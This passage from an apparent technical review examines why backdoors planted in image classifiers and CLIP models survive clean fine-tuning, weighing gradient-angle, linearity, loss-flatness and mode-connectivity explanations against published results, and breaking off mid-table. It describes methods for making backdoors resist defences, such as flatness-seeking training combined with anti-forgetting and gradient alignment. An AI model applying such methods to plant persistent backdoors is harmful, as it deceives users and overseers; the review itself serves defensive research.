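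The paper counts angles of about 70° as orthogonal, citing earlier work on forgetting in wide networks. But the effect of a clean step on the backdoor loss is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so the effect is about a third of what it would be if the gradients were parallel. Unrelated gradients would be much closer to perpendicular, since two random directions in 11 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Even by the 70° standard, only seven of the 13 attacks with a reported angle count as orthogonal at epoch 100, and only one does at epoch 10.

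The measurement also doesn't match the theorem, which requires the total movement of the weights to be perpendicular to the gradient on every triggered input. The measurement compares two average gradients at a single point in training. Suppose two clean examples have gradients of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the backdoor gradient is (1, 0). The average clean gradient is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the backdoor gradient, though neither clean example's gradient is. If the network fits the first example sooner, the second dominates the average, which is then no longer perpendicular to the backdoor gradient.

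Another difficulty is that gradients at a well-fitted network are small and noisy. By epoch 100 the network fits the backdoor and most of the clean data, so a few remaining errors can account for most of each average gradient. The angle between two gradients doesn't depend on their lengths, so a negligible gradient counts as much as a large one. Random differences between batches also push the measured angle towards 90°. For example, two identical gradients will appear to be about 60° apart if each is measured with unrelated noise as long as the gradient itself.

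Noise may explain why 12 of the 13 attacks had a larger angle at epoch 100 than at epoch 10. The angle for the clean network also grew, from 31.1° to 42.3°, even though that network had no backdoor.

The angle also depends heavily on the network. For the same patch attack, it fell from 78.8° to 47.1° when Zhang and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth alternative. In small networks, it rose from 59.7° with four convolutional layers to 76.2° with eight. The ASR was 99% or higher in all these networks, so a backdoor can be planted equally well at very different angles.

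### Linear backdoors

Zhang and colleagues propose a second property, linearity. To measure it, they pick out the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered inputs, add random noise to the inputs of this subnetwork, and test how well a linear function predicts the changes in its outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. At epoch 100, the score was 0.99 for the patch and 0.68 for the composite trigger, compared with 0.47 for the clean network.

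They attribute this to the trigger pushing ReLU neurons far above zero, where the neurons respond linearly. That could also help the backdoor survive clean training. If a neuron's total before the ReLU is 10 on a triggered input and clean training lowers it to 8, the neuron stays active and loses only a fifth of its output. The same drop would switch off a neuron whose total was 0.5.

They also claim to prove that this linear response persists through clean training. The proof relies on the backdoor subnetwork not overlapping or conflicting with the rest of the network, which is again the point in dispute. The experimental evidence is better. In the two-stage experiment, the linearity score was 0.92 before the clean epochs and 0.94 after them. But a response can stay perfectly linear while it shrinks, so the score alone can't explain why the backdoor kept working.

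### The most perpendicular backdoor was the easiest to remove

If perpendicular gradients protect a backdoor, the patch should be the hardest to remove and the composite trigger the easiest. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they tested neural attention distillation (NAD), a defence that trains the suspect network to copy the internal attention patterns of a teacher network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for eight triggers, along with results for *Selective Amnesia*, the defence that first trains on wrong labels:

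| Trigger | Angle | Cosine | ASR after NAD | ASR after *Selective Amnesia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.8° | 0.19 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Learned invisible noise | 72.8° | 0.30 | 100% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | 72.6° | 0.30 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Striped pattern | 72.2° | 0.31 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Slight warping | 65.4° | 0.42 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Photo filter | 62.4° | 0.46 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.48 | 99.0% | 27.0% |
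| Composite | 43.0° | 0.73 | 93.9% | 52.4% |

This doesn't strictly contradict their theorem, which is about clean training. NAD also follows the gradient of its attention loss, which can overlap with the backdoor gradient even when the clean gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient from the wrong labels in *Selective Amnesia* can overlap with it too. But if orthogonality doesn't protect a backdoor from these defences, it is odd that the least orthogonal trigger resisted them so well.

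Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor with highly orthogonal gradients is easy for a defence to isolate. This makes sense in simple cases like the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 6), where setting the third weight to zero removes the backdoor without changing any clean output. But a composite trigger depends on features that the network also needs for clean images, so a defence can't remove it without affecting clean outputs.

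Work on detection offers some indirect support for this. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a distance between a network's normal task and its backdoor task. Take any function with values between 0 and 1, and compare its average on normal input-label pairs with its average on the backdoor task's pairs. The distance is the largest difference any such function can give, and a distance of 0 means the tasks are identical. Across four datasets and six detection methods, they found that backdoors closer to the normal task were harder to detect. But this distance describes data, not weight gradients, and a backdoor that is easy to detect isn't necessarily easy to remove.

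The attacks in the middle of the table are a much bigger problem for this reading. The noise, blended and striped triggers have angles within 0.6° of each other, but their ASRs after NAD were 100%, 2.2% and 96.5%. The warping and photo-filter triggers have smaller angles, and NAD removed both. Of the 13 attacks, the nine that NAD removed had an average angle of 70.4°, and the four that survived averaged 62.2°. Without the composite trigger, the survivors' average rises to 68.7°, so that one attack accounts for most of the apparent relationship.

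The outcome for the same trigger can also change with the dataset. On a dataset of German traffic signs, NAD cut the ASR of the learned-noise trigger to 0.02% but left that of the photo-filter trigger at 70.8%, although it had removed the photo-filter backdoor on CIFAR-10.

*Selective Amnesia* reduced the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks to below 4%, usually while lowering clean accuracy by two to five points. The large residuals from its wrong labels can apparently overcome most backdoors, whatever their gradient angle.

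### Whether a smaller angle means clean training helps the backdoor

Another reading takes the measured angles at face value. They are all below 90°, so a small training step on clean data should strengthen the backdoor. If the gradients have equal lengths, the step strengthens the composite backdoor almost four times as much as the patch backdoor. On this reading, the composite backdoor survives because clean training keeps reinforcing it, which is plausible for a trigger made of ordinary features.

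This inference fits the two extremes of the table but does no better in the middle. It also implies that clean training strengthens the patch backdoor, which conflicts with the negative inner products Zhan and colleagues measured in coding models and with the earlier calculation for an exact minimum of the attacker's training loss.

Weight decay, which that calculation left out, could account for the difference. With weight decay of strength λ, the attacker's training settles where

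$$(1-\alpha)\,g_c + \alpha\, g_b = -\lambda\theta$$

With weight decay, the clean and backdoor gradients can share a component that the decay balances. For example, once a network classifies clean and triggered inputs as the attacker intended, scaling up all its final scores lowers both losses, while weight decay pulls the scale back down.

Suppose 10% of the data is poisoned, λθ is (1, 0), the clean gradient is (−1, −0.1) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 0.9). These numbers satisfy the equation, and the angle between the gradients is about 48°, so a clean step without weight decay would strengthen the backdoor. If the defender uses the same weight decay, the total gradient is (−1, −0.1) + (1, 0) = (0, −0.1). Its inner product with the backdoor gradient is −0.09, so the step weakens the backdoor. An angle below 90° between the clean and backdoor gradients therefore doesn't establish that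 fine-tuning helps the attacker. A better test would be the inner product of the backdoor gradient with the total gradient, including weight decay.

### Changing the angle of a single attack

The triggers in the table differ in many ways besides their angles. A fairer comparison keeps the trigger and changes how the attacker trains the network, which Zhang and colleagues also did on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the gradient angle and the ASR after NAD:

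| Version of the attack | Patch | Blended image | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10% poisoned data | 79.0°, 0.8% | 72.8°, 0.01% | 59.8°, 4.6% |
| Works on only one class | 47–50°, 12–43% | 50–52°, 6–33% | 50–53°, 9–13% |
| Activations kept close to those of a clean network | 65.6°, 6.7% | 58.6°, 3.2% | 55.8°, 3.9% |
| Low confidence in the attacker's class | 66.4°, 17.8% | 62.6°, 1.5% | 67.4°, 1.5% |

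The second row is the best evidence that less orthogonal backdoors are harder to remove. In that row, each trigger works only on images of one class, so the backdoor depends on the class as well as the trigger. The angle fell for all three triggers, and NAD left more of the backdoor in place.

Even so, the angle may not be the cause. If a backdoor depends on the features of one class, clean training maintains those features whatever the overall angle. Similar angles also led to very different outcomes. For the patch, one pair of source and target classes gave an angle of 50.3° and an ASR of 12% after NAD, while another gave 49.4° and 43%.

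The third row doesn't fit this pattern. Forcing the network's activations to resemble those of a clean network also reduced the angles, but NAD still removed all three backdoors almost completely. The warping trigger had an angle of 55.8°, much smaller than that of the striped pattern that survived NAD, yet its ASR after NAD was only 3.9%.

In the last row, the attacker trained the network to be less confident about triggered inputs, which reduced its probability for the attacker's class from 99% to about 68%. The patch became harder to remove, even though clean training had a smaller score gap to close. NAD still removed the other two. The patch result suggests that the initial score gap isn't the main thing protecting a backdoor from this defence.

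The angles give little sign that backdoors become more entangled at low poisoning rates, where the network sees fewer examples from which to learn a separate rule. When the share of poisoned data fell from 50% to 1%, the patch angle fell from 80.2° to 77.9° and the warping angle from 63.5° to 61.4°, while the blended angle rose from 71.5° to 74.3°. After NAD, every one of these backdoors had an ASR below 5%. The features could still become more entangled in a way that an average gradient angle doesn't capture, or at poisoning rates below 1%.

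### An attack designed to align the gradients

CLIP models match images with captions by turning each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching pairs together. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a CLIP model match any image containing the trigger with captions about bananas. The attack makes the embeddings of triggered images cluster tightly near those of real bananas. The paper claims to prove that clean training then can't work against the backdoor, at least when the training steps are small.

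Let u be the vector from the average embedding of other images to the average banana embedding, and let m be its length. Let Δ be the remaining gap between the average banana and the average triggered image. The proof takes u as the direction of the clean gradient in embedding space and u + Δ as that of the backdoor gradient. Their inner product satisfies

$$u\cdot(u+\Delta) \ge m\,(m-\lVert\Delta\rVert)$$

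which is positive if the gap is shorter than m. If triggered images look enough like bananas to the network, then anything that improves its handling of bananas also helps the backdoor.

Weight gradients require one more step. A matrix J, the Jacobian, describes how each weight affects the embeddings, and the inner product of the weight gradients becomes uᵀG(u + Δ), where G = JJᵀ. This matrix can stretch some directions more than others. If κ is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, the inner product is guaranteed not to be negative when

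$$m > \kappa\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With m = 2 and a gap of 0.5, this is true for κ = 3 but not for κ = 10. The theorem also assumes that G doesn't reduce any direction to zero. To conclude that the backdoor loss won't rise, Liang and colleagues further assume that the loss has limited curvature and that the clean step is small enough.

The weak point is using the same J for clean and triggered images. In a real network each image has its own Jacobian, so the relevant matrix is the clean image's Jacobian times the transpose of the triggered image's. This product is the tangent kernel between clean and triggered inputs, and it need not behave like G. If training on a clean banana barely affects the embedding of a triggered image, the inner product can be close to zero however similar the two embeddings are. This theorem therefore assumes a positive overlap, unlike the first theorem by Zhang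 and colleagues, which assumes there is none.

The measured effect is much weaker than the theory suggests. Liang and colleagues describe the clean and backdoor gradients as "co-directional", but they report an average cosine of 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 88° and makes the gradients very nearly perpendicular. After clean fine-tuning, the average cosine was 0.045.

They also report that 92% of batches had a positive cosine after fine-tuning and that a quarter had a cosine below −0.043, which can't both be true of the same batches. The averages may still be right, but the claim that the gradients reliably align needs better evidence.

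After ten epochs of fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, the backdoor's ASR was still 99.99%. An earlier version of the attack, without the gradient-alignment design, had an average cosine of −0.001 and kept an ASR of 92.5%. The same fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a patch backdoor from 97.0% to 64.5% and that of a warping backdoor from 98.4% to 32.5%.

The earlier version is better evidence for the orthogonality explanation than any of the CIFAR-10 angles, because its gradients were close to perpendicular and it mostly survived. But the angles for the patch and warping backdoors, which faded, are missing. Unrelated gradients in a large network tend to be nearly perpendicular, so these two backdoors could have had the same angle and still faded. The fine-tuning also used a learning rate of only 0.0000045, which makes a backdoor more likely to survive.

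Having a gradient nearly perpendicular to that of the ordinary clean loss doesn't protect a backdoor against a different training objective. Liang and colleagues also tested a defence that trains on artificial combinations of clean samples. It cut the ASR of the earlier version of the attack to 1.6%, while the newer version stayed at 96.3%. The rise in the average cosine from −0.001 to 0.035 seems too small to explain so large a difference. The newer attack also reduces the curvature of the backdoor loss around the trained weights, so the same movement of the weights may damage the backdoor less.

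## Flat and sharp regions of the loss

Gradient angles describe only the start of fine-tuning. Over a longer run, whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the losses curve. Some papers argue that backdoors persist because the backdoored network sits in a flat region of the loss, while others argue that backdoored networks sit in unusually sharp regions. Much of this disagreement arises because the papers measure different losses, or the same loss in different directions.

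The Hessian H is a loss's matrix of second derivatives, which appeared earlier in the formula for large steps. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small move δ raises the loss by about

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

If δ has length one, δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of δ. Papers usually summarize the Hessian H by its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the individual weights.

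Neither λ_max nor the trace gives the curvature in the direction that matters for a backdoor. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 600 along one weight and 0.001 along another. Both λ_max and the trace are about 600, so the loss looks very sharp by either measure. But moving the second weight by 3 raises the loss by only ½ × 0.001 × 9 = 0.0045.

### Two kinds of flatness

A backdoor can survive because the clean loss is flat around the backdoored weights, so training on clean data does not move the weights away. It can also survive when the weights do move, if the backdoor loss is flat enough that the backdoor still works.

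Suppose the weights vary along a single direction in weight space, with position x. The backdoored weights are at x = 3, and the clean loss is ½hx², which has curvature h and its minimum at x = 0. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If η = 0.01 and h = 0.001, x shrinks by about 1% over 1,000 steps, from 3 to 2.97. If h = 1, it shrinks to about 0.0001 over the same number of steps.

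Now let the backdoor loss be ½k(x − 3)², so that it is zero at the starting weights. After the same 1,000 steps:

| Clean curvature h | Backdoor curvature k | Distance moved | Rise in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0000045 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00045 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the cross-entropy loss on a single triggered input is 0.045, the model still gives the attacker's class a probability of 96%, but at a loss of 4.5 the probability is only 1%. The backdoor survives if either the loss on clean data or the loss on triggered inputs is flat.

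Flatness of the clean loss is mostly a new name for explanations that came up earlier. For a network with two classes, let f be the score, p the predicted probability of the correct class and u a direction of length one. Near a good fit, the clean curvature along u is approximately

$$h \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,(\nabla f(x)\cdot u)^2\,\big]$$

averaged over clean examples. This is small if the network is confident about its correct answers, which is the small-residual explanation. It is also small if moving along u barely changes the outputs on clean data, as happens with dormant neurons or a trigger outside the clean data. In the earlier linear example, where clean inputs overlapped with the trigger by an amount a, the clean curvature along the trigger weight was a².

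A separate explanation is that a backdoor survives because its loss is flat. If so, the weights should be able to move far in directions that matter to clean data without breaking the backdoor. The straight-line experiment by Wei and colleagues is evidence against this. Along the fine-tuning direction, the clean loss was flatter than the backdoor loss, and the backdoor had survived because fine-tuning stopped too soon.

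### Whether backdoored networks are sharper

Karim and colleagues make two conjectures. The first is that a backdoored network has to learn two data distributions and therefore ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean one. The second is that proper fine-tuning moves it to a smoother minimum, which removes the backdoor. They computed the Hessian of the clean loss for the CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison of ordinary and natural gradient descent:

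| What they trained | λ_max | Trace | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original networks) | 564–716 | 6,626–8,046 | Working |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 447–613 | 5,177–6,830 | Working |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 1.2–2.8 | 8–17 | Almost gone |
| Whole network, ordinary gradient descent | 2.3–4.7 | 16–28 | Almost gone |

The striking correlation doesn't show that sharpness keeps a backdoor in place. The loss was much flatter for a purified network (λ_max of 2.7) than for one trained only on clean data (20.1), so some of the flattening probably comes from fine-tuning itself. The missing control is to fine-tune a clean network in the same way and see whether its λ_max also falls.

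Karim and colleagues also reason about a different loss from the one they measured. They argue that the network must have a non-smooth loss surface because a tiny trigger causes a large change in its prediction. But they measured the loss on clean data, which contains no triggered inputs, so a steep response to the trigger need not appear in that loss. They leave the mathematical analysis to future work.

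The quadratic suggests another reason for the pattern. At a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier 1 − 0.01h is below −1 whenever the curvature h is above 200, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it. A typical momentum setting raises that limit to about 380. The original networks had a λ_max above 560, and Karim and colleagues fine-tuned them at 0.01. If the fine-tuning images gave similar curvatures, training the whole network would have pushed the weights out of the original minimum until they reached a flatter region, probably damaging the backdoor on the way. On this account, a sharp clean loss makes a backdoor easier to remove.

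Training only the last layer avoids this instability if the sharp directions lie in the frozen layers. Natural gradient descent may have succeeded there because it corrects for curvature. Near a good fit, the Fisher matrix approximately equals the Hessian of the clean loss. In the one-dimensional example, the natural gradient step therefore divides the gradient hx by h, which multiplies x by 1 − η whatever the curvature. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, a displacement of 3 almost vanishes even if h is only 0.001.

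This fits a backdoor that lies in a nearly flat direction of the clean loss. So does the result of running ordinary gradient descent on the last layer for 2,500 epochs instead of 100, which reduced the blended backdoor's ASR to 7% but left the patch backdoor's at 82%. A network can have a λ_max in the hundreds and still be flat along the backdoor's direction. The patch network's trace of 6,626, spread over about 11 million weights, gives an average curvature of only 0.0006.

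The measurements are in dispute. Wu and colleagues estimated the Hessian from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, once with clean images and once with triggered ones. On clean images, most of their backdoored networks were at relatively flat points. They describe the network with the warping trigger as very sharp, but its λ_max was 176.2, less than a third of the lowest value for the original networks in the table above.

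The two results conflict even though both teams measured the clean loss, used the same 18-layer architecture, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, and tested a patch and a blended image. Differences in the number of images, or in training settings that changed the size of the weights or the confidence of the predictions, might explain some of the disagreement. The claim that backdoored networks have an unusually sharp clean loss is doubtful until someone measures both sets of networks in the same way.

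The two teams also differ on how purification affects the loss. Wu and colleagues examined four defences and found that the loss generally became sharper, especially after one that prunes neurons and one that unlearns suspicious training examples. The clean loss was flat after the other two, which are based on fine-tuning. Purification therefore doesn't require a flatter clean loss, but the second conjecture is only about fine-tuning and may still hold in that case.

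### Fine-tuning towards a flatter clean loss

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights surrounded by low loss. Before each update, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, turned this into a defence called FT-SAM. It trains on clean data to solve

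$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L_c(w+\epsilon)$$

where T_w is a diagonal matrix of the sizes of the weights, and ρ limits how far the temporary move ε can go. Dividing by T_w measures each change as a fraction of the weight. To first order, the worst move is

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g_c}{\lVert T_w\,g_c\rVert_2}$$

Suppose two weights of 10 and 1 have equal gradients and ρ is 0.1. The formula moves the larger weight by about 1, or 10% of its size, and the smaller one by about 0.01, or 1% of its size. FT-SAM therefore disturbs large weights far more, even relative to their size.

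The emphasis on large weights is deliberate, because Zhu and colleagues found that neurons responding strongly to the trigger tended to have them. When they fine-tuned a network with a blended backdoor on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs, weight sizes hardly changed and the ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients in the last convolutional layer were very small, and no larger for backdoor neurons than for others. Under FT-SAM, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had larger gradients, and the largest weights changed a lot.

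Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 95.7% before any defence, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.2% before any defence to 92.1% after FT-SAM. This is strong evidence that FT-SAM works on these networks, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because FT-SAM has other effects too. It shrinks large weights, and its temporary changes to the weights make the network fit clean data less well, which enlarges the residuals.

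The quadratic suggests that these side effects matter. With a clean curvature of 0.001, the gradient at x = 3 is 0.003. Temporarily moving x to 3.3 raises the gradient only to 0.0033, so SAM would hardly speed up the removal of a backdoor along this direction. Most of its effect must come from changing other weights, which creates errors on clean examples and so changes the gradient along the backdoor's direction.

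Karim and colleagues also tested SAM, with much less benefit, so using an optimizer that seeks flat regions is evidently not enough by itself. When they trained the whole network, SAM lowered the ASR by at most about two points more than ordinary gradient descent, which had already removed most of the backdoors. When they trained only the last layer, SAM left an ASR of 82–92%. Their version limited the total length of the temporary move but did not scale it to the size of each weight.

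The two papers also disagree about plain fine-tuning. For a blended backdoor in the same type of network, Karim and colleagues report an ASR of 4.8% after fine-tuning, while Zhu and colleagues report 82.2%. Clean accuracy dropped by 6.5 points in Karim and colleagues' experiment, but by only one point in Zhu and colleagues'. The fine-tuning that removed the backdoor was apparently much more disruptive, as expected from the instability argument for a network with a very sharp clean loss.

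### Backdoors with a flat backdoor loss

A direct test of backdoor-loss flatness would measure the curvature before fine-tuning and check whether the flatter backdoors survive more often. Wu and colleagues provide the measurements and Zhu and colleagues the outcomes, for seven of the same triggers and the same architecture:

| Trigger | Backdoor loss before defence | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
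|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency pattern | Flat | 93.9% |
| Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | Flat | 35.5% |
| Striped pattern | Flat | 5.7% |
| Invisible pattern generated for each image | Sharp | 90.0% |
| Visible pattern generated for each image | Sharp | 65.9% |
| Simple patch | Sharp | 1.7% |
| Slight warping | Sharp | 1.3% |

The three flat backdoors had an average ASR of 45% after fine-tuning and the four sharp ones had 40%, so flatness and survival were almost unrelated. The two papers may have used different trained networks, and seven triggers are too few for a firm conclusion. But if overall flatness were the main protection for ordinary backdoors, the striped pattern should have survived and the invisible pattern should not have.

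One likely reason for the failure is that λ_max measures curvature in the sharpest direction, and fine-tuning may move the weights in a different one. If the backdoor loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and zero along another, and fine-tuning changes only the second, the backdoor survives despite its high λ_max. The relevant quantity is δᵀH_bδ, where H_b is the Hessian of the backdoor loss and δ is the change fine-tuning makes to the weights.

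Wu and colleagues also warn against measuring the Hessian of the backdoor loss on a purified network. Purified weights are no longer at a minimum of that loss, so its gradient isn't zero and the curvature alone doesn't describe how a small change in the weights would affect the loss. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the attacker's class. This is about 0.001 whether p is 99.9% or 0.1%, so the loss can be equally flat whether the backdoor works perfectly or is completely broken.

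Experiments that change the attacker's training give flatness more support. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, compared networks in which the attacker used SAM, protection against forgetting, both or neither. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASRs after each defence were:

| Attacker's training | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
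|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| SAM only | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Protection against forgetting only | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seeking flatness alone did little to protect the backdoor from plain fine-tuning. Adding it to protection against forgetting raised the ASR after fine-tuning at 0.01 from 40.5% to 100%. The combination also kept the ASR at 100% on German traffic signs, but was less reliable on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where ASRs after the same defences ranged from 36% to 100% across several triggers and versions.

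The result for SAM alone against FT-SAM is a problem for the second conjecture by Karim and colleagues, because a flat minimum of the clean loss can evidently contain a working backdoor. The attacker applied SAM to clean and poisoned examples together, which should have flattened the clean loss as well as the backdoor loss. The backdoor worked perfectly, and FT-SAM, which is designed to find flat regions, did not remove it.

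FT-SAM removes backdoors by seeking flat regions of the loss, and some attacks preserve backdoors the same way. These results are compatible because FT-SAM lowers only the clean loss around the weights, while the attacker also lowers the backdoor loss there, so the backdoor keeps working when the weights change.

Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a flat backdoor loss. Pham and colleagues found that early in fine-tuning, the clean gradients were much smaller in networks with the combined protection than in ordinary backdoored ones. The weights probably moved less as a result, so a flat clean loss could explain part of the result. To separate the two effects, someone would have to move the weights of both kinds of network the same distance and compare how much the backdoor loss rises. The *Neurotoxin* results are ambiguous in the same way.

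Liang and colleagues use curvature to complete their theory of why a backdoor in a CLIP model persists. If κ is the greatest curvature of the backdoor loss near the trained weights and φ is the angle between the two gradients, a standard bound for one clean step is

$$\Delta L_b \le -\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\varphi+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the help that the backdoor gets from aligned gradients, and the second is the most damage that curvature can do. The bound guarantees no damage if

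$$\eta \le \frac{2\cos\varphi\,\lVert g_b\rVert}{\kappa\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

Halving the curvature doubles the range of safe learning rates, so the theory is right that flatness helps the attacker. But the fine-tuning experiment hardly tests this. If the gradients are equal in length and their cosine is the measured average of 0.035, the experiment's learning rate of 0.0000045 would be safe for any curvature up to about 15,600.

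A flat region only needs to be as wide as the distance fine-tuning moves the weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning moves a large model's weights so little that they tend to stay in the pre-trained model's basin, the low-loss region around its weights, so local flatness is enough in practice. The argument isn't about backdoors, and it applies to them only if the backdoor loss is also low across that basin.

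### Sharpness that depends on the scale of the weights

Sharpness can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, suppose a network with one ReLU neuron and output f = v·ReLU(wx) is trained with squared-error loss to output 1 when x = 1. The weights v = 0.1, w = 10 and v = 1, w = 1 both fit perfectly. They also give the same output for every other x, because ReLU(wx) = w·ReLU(x) when w is positive, so the output depends on the weights only through their product vw.

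At a perfect fit, λ_max for this network is v² + w², which is about 100 for the first pair of weights and 2 for the second, though the function is the same. Rescaling the weights can therefore make a sharp minimum look flat. The same can happen in networks with normalization layers, where doubling all the weights feeding into such a layer leaves its output essentially unchanged but cuts the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter. Differences in weight size could explain part of the gap between Karim and colleagues' measurements and Wu and colleagues', since both used the ordinary Hessian.

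One reply is to measure each weight's change as a fraction of that weight's size. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) defines sharpness both with and without this scaling. Ordinary worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss over all weight changes ε of length at most ρ. The magnitude-aware version limits the length of T_w⁻¹ε instead, which is the same scaling that FT-SAM uses.

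In the one-neuron example, ordinary sharpness with ρ = 0.1 is about 0.5 for the first pair of weights and 0.01 for the second. But if v changes by a fraction a and w by a fraction b, the loss rises by about ½(a + b)² for either pair, so the magnitude-aware sharpness is about 0.01 for both.

The objection is less damaging for backdoor persistence because gradient descent is also sensitive to the scale of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step corrects a small error almost completely with the first pair of weights, but by only about 2% with the second. Raw curvature is therefore relevant to how fast fine-tuning will change a particular network, even though it is a poor way to compare the functions that two networks compute. Measuring the rise in the backdoor loss along the fine-tuning path avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on a separate choice of scale.

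Magnitude-aware sharpness doesn't correct for confidence. Doubling all the final scores leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme. If this widens the gap between two scores from 4 to 8, p(1 − p) falls from about 0.018 to 0.0003, and the loss becomes flatter by either definition when the network is right. In the natural-gradient experiment, changing only the last layer cut λ_max across all the weights about 200-fold for the patch. Greater confidence on clean images could cause that drop whether or not the backdoor remained.

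Tan and colleagues also argue that standard measurements can miss sharpness because they average the loss over a whole dataset and examine only one setting of the weights. The loss can be sharp on a few examples but flat on average, and the weights can sit in a narrow flat region next to a sharp one. To measure their alternative, directional sharpness, they take a series of small SAM-style steps based on random batches and record the sharpness after each step. They report that this method reliably flagged backdoored and overfitted models, including when test accuracy and static sharpness failed to.

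Their results are meant to certify that a model performs well on new data, so they don't establish which backdoors survive fine-tuning. But the same approach could help answer that question if researchers applied the moves using clean batches and recorded the backdoor loss after each move. The clean loss would then determine where the weights went, and the backdoor loss would show whether the rule still worked there.

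## Paths in weight space between backdoored and clean networks

Curvature describes a loss only near one set of weights. To compare networks that are further apart, researchers connect them with a path through weight space and measure the loss along it. Two networks are mode-connected if a given loss stays low along some path between them. Following a path with low loss on clean data from a backdoored network to one without the backdoor removes the backdoor and preserves performance on the normal task. Such paths exist, but fine-tuning doesn't necessarily follow them.

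### How to build a path

The simplest path between the weights w₁ and w₂ of two trained networks with the same architecture is the straight line (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. If the networks were trained independently, the loss usually rises steeply in the middle of this line. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a path as free of barriers if the loss at every point is at most the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. For example, if the endpoints have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, a loss above 0.2 at the midpoint is a barrier.

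A curve can go around a barrier. The usual choice is the quadratic Bézier curve, which has one extra set of weights θ, called the control point:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2$$

At t = 0.1, the network is 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂. At t = 0.5, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. Training keeps the endpoints fixed and adjusts only θ, to minimize the average loss along the curve:

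$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[L(\phi(t))\big]$$

Each training step picks a random t, builds the network φ(t) and computes its loss on a batch of data. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is that network's gradient multiplied by 2t(1 − t), so points near the middle of the curve affect θ most.

The loss in this formula is normally the clean loss, which can stay flat along a path while the backdoor loss changes. In the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 6), the third weight affects the output only when the trigger is present, and the attack fails once this weight drops below about 3. Suppose both endpoints have a third weight of 6. If the control point also has 6, the backdoor works along the whole curve. If the control point has −6, the third weight along the curve is 6 − 24t(1 − t), which reaches zero at t = 0.5, and the attack fails between about t = 0.15 and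 t = 0.85.

The clean loss is identical on both curves because the third input is zero in all clean data. Training θ on clean data would therefore leave its third weight unchanged. If training on clean data can find a backdoor-free path between two real networks, their backdoors must be less separate from the clean task than the one in this example.

### Two backdoored networks joined with clean images

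Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found that a path trained on clean data can connect two backdoored networks through networks in which the backdoor rarely works. They trained the two networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the bottom right corner and the attacker's label. They then trained a Bézier curve between the networks for 100 epochs, using between 50 and 2,500 clean images. The attack success rate was at least 98% at both ends of the curve (t = 0 and t = 1), but close to zero from roughly t = 0.1 to t = 0.9.

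They compared points on the curve with plain fine-tuning and with pruning followed by fine-tuning. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and the ASR, for a CIFAR-10 network and for one trained on photos of house numbers:

| Method | 2,500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
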